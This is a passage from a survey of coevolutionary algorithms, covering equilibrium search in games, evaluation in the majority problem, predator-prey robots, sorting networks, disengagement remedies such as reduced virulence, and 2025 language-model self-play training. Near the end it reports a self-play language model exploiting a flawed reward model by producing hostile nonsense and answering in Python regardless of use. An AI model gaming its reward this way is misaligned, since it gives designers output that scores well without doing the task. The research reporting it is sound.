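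With worst-contest scoring, the pair still circles the equilibrium, usually at about the same distance, but the crossings bring it closer. When the opponents lie on both sides of the equilibrium, a player far from it does very badly against some of them, so players near it score higher. Hevia Fajardo and Lehre prove that the search needs at most d²/r − r generations on average, where r is the greatest distance between a parent and its offspring. For d = 100 and r = 5, the bound is 1,995 generations.

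The two proofs cover slightly different algorithms. The proof for average scoring uses random mutations, whereas the proof for worst-contest scoring assumes that each parent produces every whole number within distance r exactly once. Hevia Fajardo and Lehre believe that the worst-contest result also holds for random mutations but have not proved it. Their experiments support this. They ran the randomised algorithm 100 times per setting on whole numbers, real numbers and strings of 500 bits. With worst-contest scoring, the number of contests grew more slowly than d² at starting distances from 25 to 250. With average scoring, it rose very steeply at distances of only 2 to 8.

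It is not known whether worst-contest scoring helps in other intransitive games. The score matches the designer's solution concept in Bilinear because the equilibrium there is also the strategy with the best worst case. In the game with a, b and c, every player loses to one of the others, so all three would have the same worst result. In a game with luck, one unlucky match could determine a player's whole score.

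### Keeping an equilibrium and deciding when to stop

Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, asked when populations that have found an equilibrium will keep it. They consider all pairs made up of one member from each population. They call an algorithm stable at a share γ if, when at least that share of pairs starts at the equilibrium, the algorithm almost certainly keeps the equilibrium for a time exponential in the population size. Their guarantees apply to strict equilibria, in which a player who deviates does worse. In Bilinear, a player whose opponent is at the equilibrium loses nothing by deviating, so they modified the game slightly for their experiments.

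Stability depends on the probability that mutation leaves both members of a selected pair unchanged. If this probability is below γ, no selection method can guarantee stability at γ in large problems of the kind studied, because mutation destroys copies of the equilibrium faster than selection can replace them. How close an algorithm can get to this limit depends on its selection rule.

One algorithm draws two pairs at random. It keeps the first pair if each member does at least as well against its partner as the corresponding member of the second pair would do against that same partner. Otherwise it keeps the second pair. If 9/16 of all pairs are at a unique strict equilibrium, the algorithm is stable when mutation leaves more than 79% of selected pairs unchanged. Benford and Lehre constructed games in which the algorithm soon loses almost every copy of the equilibrium pair when mutation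 leaves less than 79% unchanged.

Another algorithm holds tournaments and scores each candidate by its worst result, as in the Bilinear proof. With ten candidates and ten opponents per tournament, it can keep half of all pairs at the equilibrium of a zero-sum game if mutation leaves just over 50% of pairs unchanged. That threshold is almost at the theoretical limit. In experiments with populations of 10,000 on three games, including the modified Bilinear, the boundary between stable and unstable runs fell between the limits that Benford and Lehre proved.

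Designers can use these limits to choose a mutation rate. Very weak mutation preserves what the search has found but slows exploration, so it helps to know how strong mutation can be before the population starts to lose those gains. Benford and Lehre also cite an earlier experiment in which an algorithm that adapted its own mutation rate settled just below the rate at which it would have lost the solution, even though that threshold was not supplied to it.

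Researchers have also studied how long the search takes to find an equilibrium in games other than Bilinear. In *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm*, Benford and Lehre (2025) derived an upper bound on this time for impartial combinatorial games, such as Nim, in which both players have the same moves available in any position.

When to stop a run and which player to take from it remain open questions. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm can store the highest scorer so far, but in coevolution, scores from different generations come from different opponents. Finding the best player so far therefore takes a lot of computation, and the result depends on which opponents are used. The timing matters less when the run is stable. In a zero-sum game with a single equilibrium, a designer can choose from each final population the player with the best worst-case result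 against the other population. If the equilibrium is present in both populations, this rule will find it.

Benford and Lehre turned this into a guarantee about regret, the extra payoff players could have earned by sticking to the best single strategy in hindsight. If an algorithm is stable and the expected time it takes to bring a share γ of pairs to the equilibrium has a known upper limit, its long-run average regret is at most that limit multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the population size. A designer cannot use this guarantee to tell whether a particular run has reached the equilibrium. The general stability guarantees also apply only once a sizeable share of pairs is at the equilibrium, so they do not ensure that the first copy of an equilibrium will survive and spread.

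## Measuring real progress in the majority problem and in pursuit games

In a number game, researchers can read a player's quality directly from its numbers. Most other problems don't allow this, but some, including the smallest versions of the majority problem, have few enough possible tests that researchers can run them all. In pursuit games between robots, nobody can list all the possible opponents, so researchers must infer progress from contests between players of different generations or different runs.

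### Nine cells and 512 tests

In the majority problem, a row of cells, each set to 0 or 1, must settle on the value that most of them began with. All the cells update together repeatedly, using the same lookup table, which gives a cell's next value from its present value and those of its near neighbours. The candidates are lookup tables and the tests are starting patterns. A table solves a pattern if every cell ends up with the starting majority value. This is hard because the majority depends on the whole row, but each cell's update uses only nearby values.

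*A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2007) used a row of nine cells, which has only 2⁹ = 512 starting patterns. Each cell's next value depended on its current value and those of two neighbours on each side, so a rule table had 32 entries and there were about 4.3 billion possible tables. A table's objective fitness was the share of the 512 patterns that it solved.

A population of 100 tables evolved against a population of 64 patterns for 200 generations, and subjective fitness depended only on the patterns in that population. For comparison, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm tested its 100 tables on all 512 patterns. It needed 51,200 contests per generation, compared with 6,400 for coevolution. Yo and de Jong ran this baseline ten times, along with ten runs for each of four ways of scoring the coevolving populations:

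- Average score. A table's score is the share of patterns it solves, and a pattern's score is the share of tables that fail it.
- Weighted score. A table earns more for solving a pattern that few other tables solve.
- Average informativeness. The average score counts for 70%, and the number of "distinctions" for 30%. A pattern makes a distinction whenever one table solves it and another does not.
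- Weighted informativeness. This uses the same 70/30 mixture, but a distinction counts for less if many patterns make it.

### The objective fitness correlation

The objective fitness correlation is the correlation between candidates' subjective and objective fitness in a given generation. When it is 1, the two agree perfectly, as they always do under exhaustive testing. When it is below 0, candidates with higher subjective fitness tend to have lower objective fitness. For example, three tables that solve 60%, 65% and 70% of all 512 patterns might solve 50%, 40% and 30% of the 64 current ones. The correlation is then −1, and an algorithm that breeds from the top scorer picks the worst of the three tables.

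In the coevolution runs, the correlation, averaged over ten runs, started high because the first patterns were random and therefore a fair sample of all 512. It fell as selection made the patterns less representative. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations within single runs, where the correlation was negative in some generations, so selection was working against the designer's goal. De Jong (2007), who introduced the measure, found that it varied substantially over time and was high in periods when the algorithm was able to improve objective quality.

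Weighted informativeness gave the highest correlation throughout and also produced the best tables. The other three methods differed much less from one another. Yo and de Jong report p-values as low as 10⁻⁸⁰, but their tests treat successive generations as independent evidence. Each generation descends from the one before, so the independent evidence is ten runs per method. The weighted score may also have been tested unfairly, because it was meant to reward patterns for defeating strong tables, but the printed formula gives more credit for defeating weak ones.

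Despite the lower correlation, all four coevolutionary methods found better tables than exhaustive testing did for the same number of contests, especially early in the runs. They could run eight generations with the contests that exhaustive testing needed for one. When Yo and de Jong compared progress per generation instead, only weighted informativeness matched exhaustive testing. The other three made less progress per generation because their scoring was inaccurate, but the extra generations more than made up for it. Rows of seven and eleven cells gave similar results.

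The result was reversed on a second problem, parity, in which a program must decide whether an odd number of its six inputs are switched on. Exhaustive testing beat all four coevolutionary methods, although weighted informativeness was still the best of them. The objective fitness correlation showed no clear pattern. Yo and de Jong suggest that the same breeding settings may not have suited both populations, since the tests were bit strings and the solutions were tree-shaped programs. The first programs were also small, so they were not a fair sample of all possible programs, and earlier researchers had already tuned the ordinary algorithm for this problem. No one has tested these explanations separately, so it is unclear when inaccurate scores that take little computation are worth using.

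### Why it helps to reward distinctions

Under average scoring, a pattern scores highest when no table solves it. But such a pattern gives every table the same result, so it doesn't help choose parents. If s of 100 tables solve a pattern, it makes s × (100 − s) distinctions. That is 2,500 if half the tables solve it, 99 if only one does and 0 if they all fail.

Yo and de Jong rescaled the number of distinctions so that the least informative pattern gets 0 and the most informative gets 1. Suppose those two patterns make 0 and 2,500 distinctions. Under average informativeness, a pattern that none of 100 tables solves scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. A pattern that 20 tables solve makes 20 × 80 = 1,600 distinctions and scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.75. Average scoring would have ranked the unsolved pattern higher.

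Weighting the distinctions also keeps the patterns varied. If 40 patterns separate table A from table B, each gets 1/40 of a point for it, while a pattern that is the only one to separate C from D gets a full point. Without the weights, selection could fill the population with near-copies that provide the same information. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* cites a proof that a limited set of tests can provide the same information as the complete set, so which tests the population contains matters more than how many.

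The tables were scored by the same formula, though the justification is less obvious. Under the same assumptions, a table that solves every current pattern gets 0.70 and one that solves 80% of them gets 0.75, so the formula can give a table a lower score for solving more patterns. It was still more accurate than average scoring in these experiments.

### Patterns that exploit a shortcut

Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, studied the majority problem with 149 cells joined in a ring. There are 2¹⁴⁹ starting patterns, too many to test, so they estimated objective fitness from random patterns in which each cell was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Most such patterns have nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, which makes them hard to classify.

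The simplest tables always turn every cell to the same value, so they are right about half the time. "Block-expanding" tables do this too, unless the pattern contains a long block of the other value, typically at least seven cells. In that case, the block spreads around the whole ring. Long blocks of 1s are more common when most cells are 1, so this shortcut correctly classifies between 55% and 72% of random patterns. The more sophisticated "particle" tables use interactions between patterns that span many cells, and usually classify at least 72% correctly.

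Pagie and Mitchell placed 900 tables and 900 patterns on a grid, with one of each at every site. They tested each table on the pattern at its own site and the eight around it. In the evolutionary version, the program generated new random patterns every generation, while in the coevolutionary version the patterns evolved too. A pattern gained fitness only if the table at its site misclassified it, and gained more if its majority was clear. Both versions used about 40 million tests per run.

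Coevolution produced particle tables in 86 of 100 runs, whereas ordinary evolution produced them in only 2. Much of the difference came from patterns that had a majority of 0s but contained a long block of 1s, or the reverse. Block-expanding tables use a long block as a proxy for the majority, and the patterns evolved to exploit this shortcut. Adversarial Goodhart helped the designer here, because tables that relied on the shortcut lost fitness.

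In a third version, only the number of 1s in each pattern evolved, and the program placed them at random. Patterns could no longer evolve deceptive blocks, and the number of successful runs fell to 23. But the best particle tables in these runs classified 80% of random patterns correctly on average, compared with 76% in the full coevolutionary version. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the evolved patterns in the full version had made the tables too specialised. These averages cover only the successful runs, 23 in the third version and 86 in the full one, so the difference might partly reflect which runs succeeded. A designer who has time for ten runs might still prefer the third version, since at least one would succeed with a probability of about 93%.

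Pagie and Mitchell also took five particle tables from generation 5,000 of one run and tested them on patterns from earlier in that run. The tables did well on patterns from the block-expanding period. On patterns from the particle period, they did worse than on random patterns with the same number of 1s. This gap was larger than it had been for tables from the particle period itself, so later tables in that run had become more vulnerable to some old tests than their predecessors were.

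### Contests with ancestors

In a pursuit game, one population evolves to catch the other, which evolves to escape. A flat fitness curve is as ambiguous here as a rising one. If predators average a score of 0.3 in both generation 1,000 and generation 10,000, both populations may have stayed the same, improved or got worse. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) calls such fitness plots "effectively meaningless" as evidence of progress.

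An oscillating fitness curve is also hard to interpret. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* describes experiments in which predators and prey took turns evolving. Each population's fitness rose during its own turn and fell during the other's, even in runs where both made lasting progress.

In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed a way to compare generations directly. At the end of a run, the best player of each generation plays the best opponent of its own generation and of every earlier one. Each result is a shaded cell in a grid called a CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponents". A run of 256 generations needs 32,896 contests for each side. If players improve steadily, they beat older opponents by larger margins, and the shading changes smoothly. If strategies return at regular intervals, players alternately win and lose against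 successively older opponents, and the plot shows diagonal bands.

Few real plots look like either ideal. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 published examples. Eight showed smooth progress, four showed no progress and ten had an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan plots as evidence of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock tested this interpretation with rock-paper-scissors.

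In the first study, each player was a set of three probabilities for choosing rock, paper or scissors. The populations cycled about every 40 generations, and the plot had diagonal bands, which became clear after image processing. In the second, each player was a small machine that chose its next move based on its opponent's last move. A single mutation could change a machine's behaviour drastically or not at all, so the populations stayed still for varying periods and then changed abruptly. They still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot had a tartan pattern.

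The third study used the same machines but chose parents at random. The players drifted without any cycle, yet this plot was also tartan. Cartlidge and Bullock could tell the two cases apart only by examining which moves the players favoured over time. In the second study, one population's shift to rock was always followed by the other's shift to paper, but the drifting populations showed no such sequence. Cartlidge and Bullock present one representative run of each kind, which shows that a tartan plot can come from either cycling or drift, but not how often it comes from drift.

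### Local, historical and global progress

A smooth CIAO plot can still mislead, because it includes only opponents that the run has produced. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, argues that nobody can call one player better than another without specifying a set of opponents and a way to combine the results. He distinguishes three kinds of progress by the opponents used:

- Local progress means that new players do better than their ancestors against current opponents.
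- Historical progress means that they do better against all the opponents encountered so far.
- Global progress means that they do better against all possible opponents.

Selection directly produces only local progress. The other two may follow, but each needs a further explanation.

Suppose there are ten possible prey strategies, all equally important, and the prey use strategy 1 in the first generation, strategy 2 in the second and strategy 3 in the third. The best predators in those generations are A, B and C:

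| Predator | Prey strategies it catches | Caught among strategies 1–3 | Caught among all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step shows local progress, because B catches the generation 2 prey that A cannot, and C catches the generation 3 prey that B cannot. The run also shows historical progress, since each predator catches more of the strategies met so far than its ancestors do. But the number caught of all ten strategies falls from 6 to 4 to 3. The run never tested the predators on strategies 4 to 8, so they could lose the ability to catch those without losing fitness.

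The mistake would become clear if the prey used the remaining strategies in order, but A would not overtake C until strategy 6. By then the algorithm might have discarded A. Miconi makes this point about algorithms that are supposed to recognise a better player eventually. Historical and global progress must agree once the search has covered every opponent, but a real search may never come close to covering them all.

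Whether historical progress guarantees global progress also depends on the solution concept, which defines what the designer is looking for. Miconi reports a proof by Ficici that there is no such guarantee if the designer wants the highest average score, even if the algorithm never discards any information. If the designer wants a Nash equilibrium, the guarantee holds, but only if the algorithm keeps everything and compares each newcomer with all past players. Such an equilibrium may require a mixture of strategies instead of a single best player.

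### Predator and prey robots

Nolfi and Floreano found a similar conflict in robot experiments published in 1998. One group of robots evolved against recent opponents, while a second group also faced champions from all earlier generations. The second group became better at beating their own ancestral opponents, but in some of the more complex settings they lost to robots from the first group, which were unfamiliar to them.

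In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon attribute this to the growing share of old opponents in each robot's evaluation. As a run continues, selection becomes tailored to that run's history, and the robots adapt to a nearly fixed set of tests, much as they would in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm.

Robots that face only current opponents can cycle through old strategies, even though each switch improves their performance against those opponents. Nolfi and Floreano introduced the "master tournament" to look beyond such local improvements by testing players from each stage of a run against opponents from both earlier and later stages. Contests with later opponents give some indication of global progress, because the players have never met those opponents. But later opponents descend from ones that shaped the players' own evolution, so they are not an independent sample.

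*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* used this method on populations of 80 predators and 80 prey over 150,000 generations, with five runs per algorithm. In the plain algorithm, every robot faced all 80 current opponents. The robots kept changing, but the tournament showed neither historical nor global progress, so testing against the whole current population did not make up for the lack of other kinds of opponent.

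The paper's "generalist" algorithm evolved 10 robots at a time against 10 varied opponents for 100 generations. It then tested the original 80 robots and the 10 new ones against all 80 opponents and kept the best 80. This test could reject a robot that had improved against its 10 training opponents but got worse against the others. It is similar to checking a machine-learning model on examples it did not see in training.

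With this algorithm, predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against contemporary prey but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Prey scored about 0.75 against contemporary predators and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000. The predators had become better hunters during the run, but their fitness against contemporary prey had fallen because the prey had improved more. Against opponents from generation 150,000, the tournament detected significant improvement up to about generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey.

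The generalist robots also beat those from the plain algorithm in contests between separate runs. This is better evidence of global progress, but it does not isolate the effect of rejecting narrow improvements. The plain algorithm evolved the whole population at once, whereas the generalist algorithm changed only a small part of it in each phase. This slower turnover could have helped preserve useful strategies.

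Nolfi and Pagliuca measured progress mainly through contests between separate runs. They compared the generalist algorithm with three that stored past opponents, running each ten times with the same total amount of simulation. They took a champion predator and a champion prey from each run and tested all 40 predators against all 40 prey. The generalist predators averaged 0.57 and the generalist prey 0.72. With the simplest method of storing past champions, the averages were 0.28 and 0.51.

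All four algorithms made global progress in the long run, but only the generalist did so consistently from one stage to the next. Nolfi and Pagliuca did not test a version that used only current opponents, so their results do not contradict Nolfi and Floreano's earlier finding.

The 40 champions are a much broader set of opponents than any single run provides, but they all control the same kind of robot in the same arena, so they may share weaknesses that none of them can exploit. The test could reveal weaknesses even in the generalist champions. One predator that caught most prey would spin harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it.

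## Tests that become too hard, from sorting networks to language models

Designers who evolve tests want them to show which solvers are better, but they usually reward tests for defeating solvers. This reward serves the designers' aim while the tests are easy, because a test that some solvers fail is more informative than one they all pass. It works against that aim once most solvers fail, as happened with the unsolvable patterns in the majority problem. If such tests take over, the populations of tests and solvers disengage.

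### Sorting sixteen numbers

The best-known success of evolving tests involved sorting networks. Each comparison in a network swaps the numbers at two positions in a list if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort every possible list with as few comparisons as possible. For lists of 16 numbers, researchers had lowered the record from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 63 in 1964, and then to 62 and 60 in 1969. Green's network of 60 was still the best known when Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to evolve a network for lists of that length.

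His candidates had between 60 and 120 comparisons, and they all started with the same 32, which most of the shortest known networks share. The population of 65,536 networks was spread over a grid, and networks mated with near neighbours. In each generation, the program tested the networks on a random sample of lists and bred only from the better half. After runs of up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparisons, no better than the record of 1962.

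Hillis found two reasons for this. The population settled into a few reasonable designs that could not improve without first getting worse. Also, after the first few generations, almost all viable networks sorted most of the test lists, so those tests revealed little about which networks were better.

He then put a second population on the same grid. Each member was a group of 10 to 20 test lists used to score the network at the same location, and the group's own score was the number of lists that network failed to sort. When a flawed design became common, tests that exposed its flaw scored well and spread, so the design couldn't stay common for long. Runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with evolving tests showed no sign of this after tens of thousands. The best network from the runs with evolving tests had 61 comparisons, one more than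 Green's.

The figures of 65 and 61 are each method's best result, not averages, although Hillis reports that evolving the tests was consistently better and faster. The runs with evolving tests could also last longer, partly because each network needed only a few tests per generation. Hillis also tried changing the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but he describes only the evolving version in detail, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from evolving the tests rather than just changing them.

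### When every test wins

Hillis's tests gained fitness only by defeating networks, yet he reported no disengagement. *Coevolution for Problem Simplification*, a later paper by Haith, Colombano and colleagues, points out that his scoring gave partial credit. A network that sorted 3 of its 15 lists scored better than one that sorted 2, even though both did badly. This protection against disengagement disappears if each contest can only be won or lost and most solvers lose.

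*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) describes how selection among the tests then makes the problem worse. Suppose 95 out of 100 tests defeat every solver, and the other 5 each lose to a few solvers. Only those 5 can separate better solvers from worse ones, but they have the lowest fitness. In tournament selection with five draws, one of them becomes a parent only if all five draws land on useful tests, which has a chance of 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. With two draws, the chance is one in 400. Weaker selection lets the useful tests last longer, but it still favors the other tests.

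Cartlidge used a number game to study how tests become too hard. Each player was a string of 100 bits, and the player with more 1s won. The solvers and the tests formed separate populations of 25, all starting with only 0s, and each member played five random opponents per generation. A mutated bit became 1 with probability 0.5 in solvers and 0.75 or 0.9 in tests. This bias imitated the many real problems in which it is easier to set a hard test than to pass one.

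In a typical run at 0.75, the tests and solvers disengaged around generation 150, re-engaged by chance, and disengaged again from about generation 250 to generation 500. While they were disengaged, all the members of each population had the same score, so mutation alone determined how the populations changed. The tests drifted towards 75 ones and the solvers towards 50, although both had been close to 100 earlier. At 0.9, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and never re-engaged.

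Larger populations and more opponents per player made this less likely but didn't rule it out. Disengagement could also cancel the whole benefit of evolving the tests. When Cartlidge instead used new random tests in every generation, most were too easy or too hard to be useful, but a few distinguished between solvers, and the solvers stayed at around 60 ones. Solvers that stayed engaged with evolving tests had about 30 more ones than that, while disengaged solvers had about 10 fewer.

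Disengagement can also follow success. Once every sorting network is perfect, all test lists score zero and the tests start to drift. Cartlidge notes that the tests are then likely to become easier, which allows flawed networks to return. A designer who takes the final population without checking it may get worse networks than the run found earlier.

### Rewarding tests that sometimes lose

Cartlidge and Seth Bullock developed a remedy called reduced virulence. The name comes from biology, where a parasite that kills its host too quickly may not have time to spread. The myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits, at first killed more than 99% of those it infected. Milder strains later became common because infected rabbits lived longer and had more time to spread them.

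An algorithm with reduced virulence first divides each test's score by the highest score of any test in that generation. The result, x, is 1 for the most successful test. It then calculates fitness as

f(x, v) = 2x/v − x²/v²

where v is the designer's setting, between 0.5 and 1. The formula is the same as 1 − (1 − x/v)², so fitness is highest when x = v and falls off on both sides.

| Setting | x = 0.25 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.75 | x = 1 |
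|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| v = 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |
| v = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

With v = 1, the tests keep their usual ranking. With v = 0.75, if the best test wins every contest, it scores 0.89, the same as a test that wins half the time, while a test that wins three-quarters of the time scores 1. If the best test wins only 40% of its contests, tests that win 30% score highest, so the formula lowers the scores of the strongest tests even when they are not especially strong.

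With v = 0.75 from the start, the populations in the number game stayed engaged throughout typical runs, even when the tests' mutation bias was 0.9. Averages over 50 runs at many combinations of bias and mutation rate showed the same pattern. Lower values of v led to fewer disengaged generations, especially when the game strongly favoured the tests.

Cartlidge also tried reduced virulence on a harder problem, sorting networks. Networks of 45 comparisons for sorting 13 numbers evolved against tests of 40 lists each, and Cartlidge measured objective fitness by running the best networks on every input they needed to handle. Over 30 runs per condition, tests with v = 0.75 or 0.5 led to significantly better networks than ordinary tests. When opponents came from anywhere in the population, the advantage shrank as the population grew from 25 to 225, as expected if the formula works by preventing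 disengagement. Ordinary evolving tests were no better than random ones until the population reached 100. When the players lived on a grid and met only their neighbours, reduced virulence helped at every population size.

Cartlidge also checked whether the formula was just another way to keep a population varied. In his coin-toss game, each test is a string of 100 letters, H or T, and the more Hs it has, the more often it tosses heads. To win after heads, a solver must match at least 30 of the test's Hs, and after tails at least 30 of its Ts. Ordinary tests made the solvers alternate between the two strategies. When solvers that beat the same test had to share the credit, half of them specialised in heads and half in tails. Each half won about half its contests and would have lost badly to an opponent that always tossed the other side. But with v = 0.5, the solvers became generalists that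 could win on either toss. These typical runs suggest that changing the tests' reward can free a population from a mediocre stable state, which it can get stuck in even when it is varied.

### Where a fixed setting fails

Milder tests keep the populations engaged but weaken the pressure to improve. Cartlidge measured this weakening by making a single population play the number game against itself, so that it couldn't disengage. Over 30 runs, the average player reached 99.1% of the maximum with v = 1, 94.8% with v = 0.75 and 75.1% with v = 0.5.

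Mutation probably explains the last figure. With v = 0.5, fitness is highest for players with half the top score, so selection favours the middle of the population and hardly pushes it in either direction. The players in this experiment were copies of the test population, whose mutated bits normally became 1 with probability 0.75, so mutation alone would have taken them to about 75%.

A lower v also can't bring disengaged populations back together. Cartlidge started some runs with the two sides already apart and found that v made no difference to how long they took to meet. When all tests have the same score, the formula gives them the same fitness, whatever v is. Only after a chance meeting does v matter again. Suppose one test loses to one solver. Under ordinary scoring, that test will probably leave no offspring, and contact may be lost in the next generation. With a lower v, it has more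 offspring than the others, and the populations move closer together.

The best value of v therefore changes during a run. Cartlidge first tried to adjust it automatically by setting v equal to engagement, a measure of how many of the possible scores occur in the population, but never below 0.5. If a player can get 11 different scores and 8 occur, engagement is (8 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 0.7, so v is 0.7. In the population that played itself, this method reached 99.2%, as good as v = 1. For sorting networks, it did no better than a fixed v of 0.5 or 0.75, because engagement was usually so low that v stayed at 0.5.

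A method from 2011, autonomous virulence adaptation, instead tries to keep the tests' average score near a target. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge give its rule for the change in v at generation t:

Δₜ = μΔₜ₋₁ + α(1 − μ)(τ − X̄ₜ)

Here X̄ₜ is the tests' average normalised score. The recommended settings are a target τ of 0.56, a learning rate α of 0.0125 and a momentum μ of 0.3. If the average stays at 0.80, v soon falls by about 0.003 per generation and takes about 80 generations to drop from 1 to 0.75. Very unequal populations may separate before then, so the method uses a faster rule in the first few generations. Under this rule, an average of 0.9 in the first generation lowers v by 0.4 at once.

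Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared this method with their own, substitution of the fittest, which acts directly on the populations. Whenever the gap δ between the two populations' average scores grows, the algorithm calculates κ = nδ^(1/δ), where n is the population size. It then replaces the κ best members of the leading population with the κ worst, reversing selection there because the scores seem to be unreliable. In the trailing population, it replaces the κ worst with the κ best. With 25 members and a gap of 0.5, κ is 7 after rounding up.

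They tried 50 combinations of mutation biases in a similar number game, with 50 runs of 1,000 generations for each. Substitution kept the populations engaged in every run for 38 of the combinations, compared with 12 for virulence adaptation. But the two methods were almost equal at finding the best possible solver. Each found it in at least 40 of the 50 runs for about 20 combinations. Some of the disengagement under virulence adaptation happened after the run had found the optimum. Engagement is only a proxy for progress, and a large improvement in it made almost no difference to how reliably the methods found the best solver.

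### The phantom parasite and the lone solver

Rosin's phantom parasite, from 1997, changes fitness much less than reduced virulence does. It adds an imaginary opponent that beats any player that has beaten all its real opponents and loses to every other player. Applied to tests, it slightly lowers the fitness of a test that defeats every solver. With five solvers, a test that defeats all five scores about the same as one that defeats four.

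In Cartlidge's number game, the phantom parasite led to less disengagement than ordinary scoring, but to more than reduced virulence (v = 0.75 or 0.5) when the game strongly favoured the tests. The result also varied irregularly with the mutation rate. In his sorting-network experiments, reduced virulence was significantly better on the grid at every population size. The phantom parasite removes the advantage of winning the last contest but still rewards tests for winning all the others, so it has an effect only when the populations have nearly separated.

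Haith and colleagues went further in 1999 and gave no fitness to a test that nobody solved. In one version of their rule, any other test earned 1 divided by the number of solvers that passed it. They used the rule to evolve controllers for a simulated craft that had to reach a fixed point and stop there within a short time. The tests were starting distances and speeds. Only 11 out of 1,000 random controllers did better than leaving the thrusters off.

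With a fixed spread of easy and hard starts, the best controllers averaged 15 on a scale where 100 is perfect. When a schedule made the starts harder over time, they did much better if the increase was slow, but reached only 25 if it was too fast. Coevolution produced a workable schedule by itself. The tests began at random, became much easier as soon as one controller solved one of them, and then gradually became harder. These results are averages over ten runs of a very simple task.

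Under this rule, a test has the highest possible fitness if exactly one controller passes it and the lowest if none does. A single bad mutation or unlucky contest can therefore drop a test from the highest fitness to the lowest. The rule also gives no guidance at the start of a run if no test is solvable. In *Comparing a Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithm for Multiobjective Optimization*, Lohn, Kraus and Haith dealt with this in a later version by requiring the designer to supply an easy test, which the algorithm adds to the early generations.

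### Language models that set problems for each other

In 2025, several groups began to train language models on problems written by another model, or by the same model in a different role. These systems use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, rather than evolution, which breeds new candidates from a population. But their designers still have to decide how to reward the model that sets the problems.

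Huang, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model. One copy writes mathematics questions and the other answers each of them several times. Nobody supplies the correct answers, so the solver's most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of its attempts that agree with that answer, the setter's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. This is a pointed version of the curve for v = 0.5. Both reach their maximum when the solver succeeds half the time, and both fall to zero at the extremes.

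The reward made the questions harder, but the answers became less reliable. Huang and colleagues used a stronger model to check the majority answers, which were used for training, and found that their accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The solver still improved over the three rounds, and a version with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on average on mathematics benchmarks.

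Hillis's program could check directly whether a list was in order. R-Zero instead uses agreement between the solver's attempts to judge both whether an answer is correct and how hard the question is. A question with two possible readings might therefore split the solver's answers evenly and earn the full reward, while a question that the solver gets wrong in the same way every time is scored as too easy.

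Other systems get their answers from outside the model. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu, Yue and colleagues have a model write small programming problems, and a computer runs the code to find the correct answer. The setter's reward is zero if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and otherwise it is 1 minus the solver's success rate. Haith and colleagues used a similar rule, and under both the reward drops abruptly to zero when a problem becomes too hard for the solver. With eight attempts per problem, the reward falls from 0.875 when the solver succeeds once to zero when it never succeeds.

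Coder-tester training needs a different safeguard, because a test that rejects every program is easy to write and useless. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025) reward a test for rejecting faulty programs only if it also accepts the correct ones. They use an existing collection of tests to determine which programs are correct. Cartlidge describes a similar idea from 1998, the "friendly competitor", in which a test earns fitness by being easy for one population of solvers and hard for another.

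The setter in *Language Self-Play* (Kuba, Gu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is closest to Hillis's tests, since its basic reward rises as the solver's score falls. A single model plays both roles, and a separate reward model scores the solver's replies. Kuba and colleagues found that the exchange could degenerate into hostile nonsense, as one would expect if nonsense is hard to answer well. They added a score for the quality of the whole exchange, which the model gives itself and which counts for both roles. With one of the reward models they tried, the solver also began answering most requests in Python code, whether or not it was useful. That failure belongs to the rules gap, because the reward model's scores were wrong and easier questions would not have corrected them.

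Disengagement also occurs in language models, but it is milder than in evolution. Their training methods commonly compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the better ones. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the problem provides no training signal. A disengaged population loses its skills to random mutation, but a model mostly stays as it was, so the main harm is wasted computation. Problems with wrong reference answers are more dangerous because the training signal can favor incorrect attempts.

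### A bounty on defeats

Tests that defeat every solver fit Manheim and Garrabrant's cobra effects better than adversarial Goodhart. The designer rewards tests for defeating solvers, hoping to get informative tests, and gets unbeatable ones. As in adversarial Goodhart, one side gains from the other's failure, but the adversary in that case is usually an outsider who already has its own aims and exploits the designer's measure. Evolved tests are selected only by the fitness function that the designer wrote.

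The label affects which remedy a designer chooses. A designer usually can't change what an outsider wants and has to make the measure harder to exploit, but a designer who sets the reward for the tests can change that reward. Reduced virulence, the phantom parasite and the reward in R-Zero all take the second approach, and none of them needs a better way of scoring the solvers.

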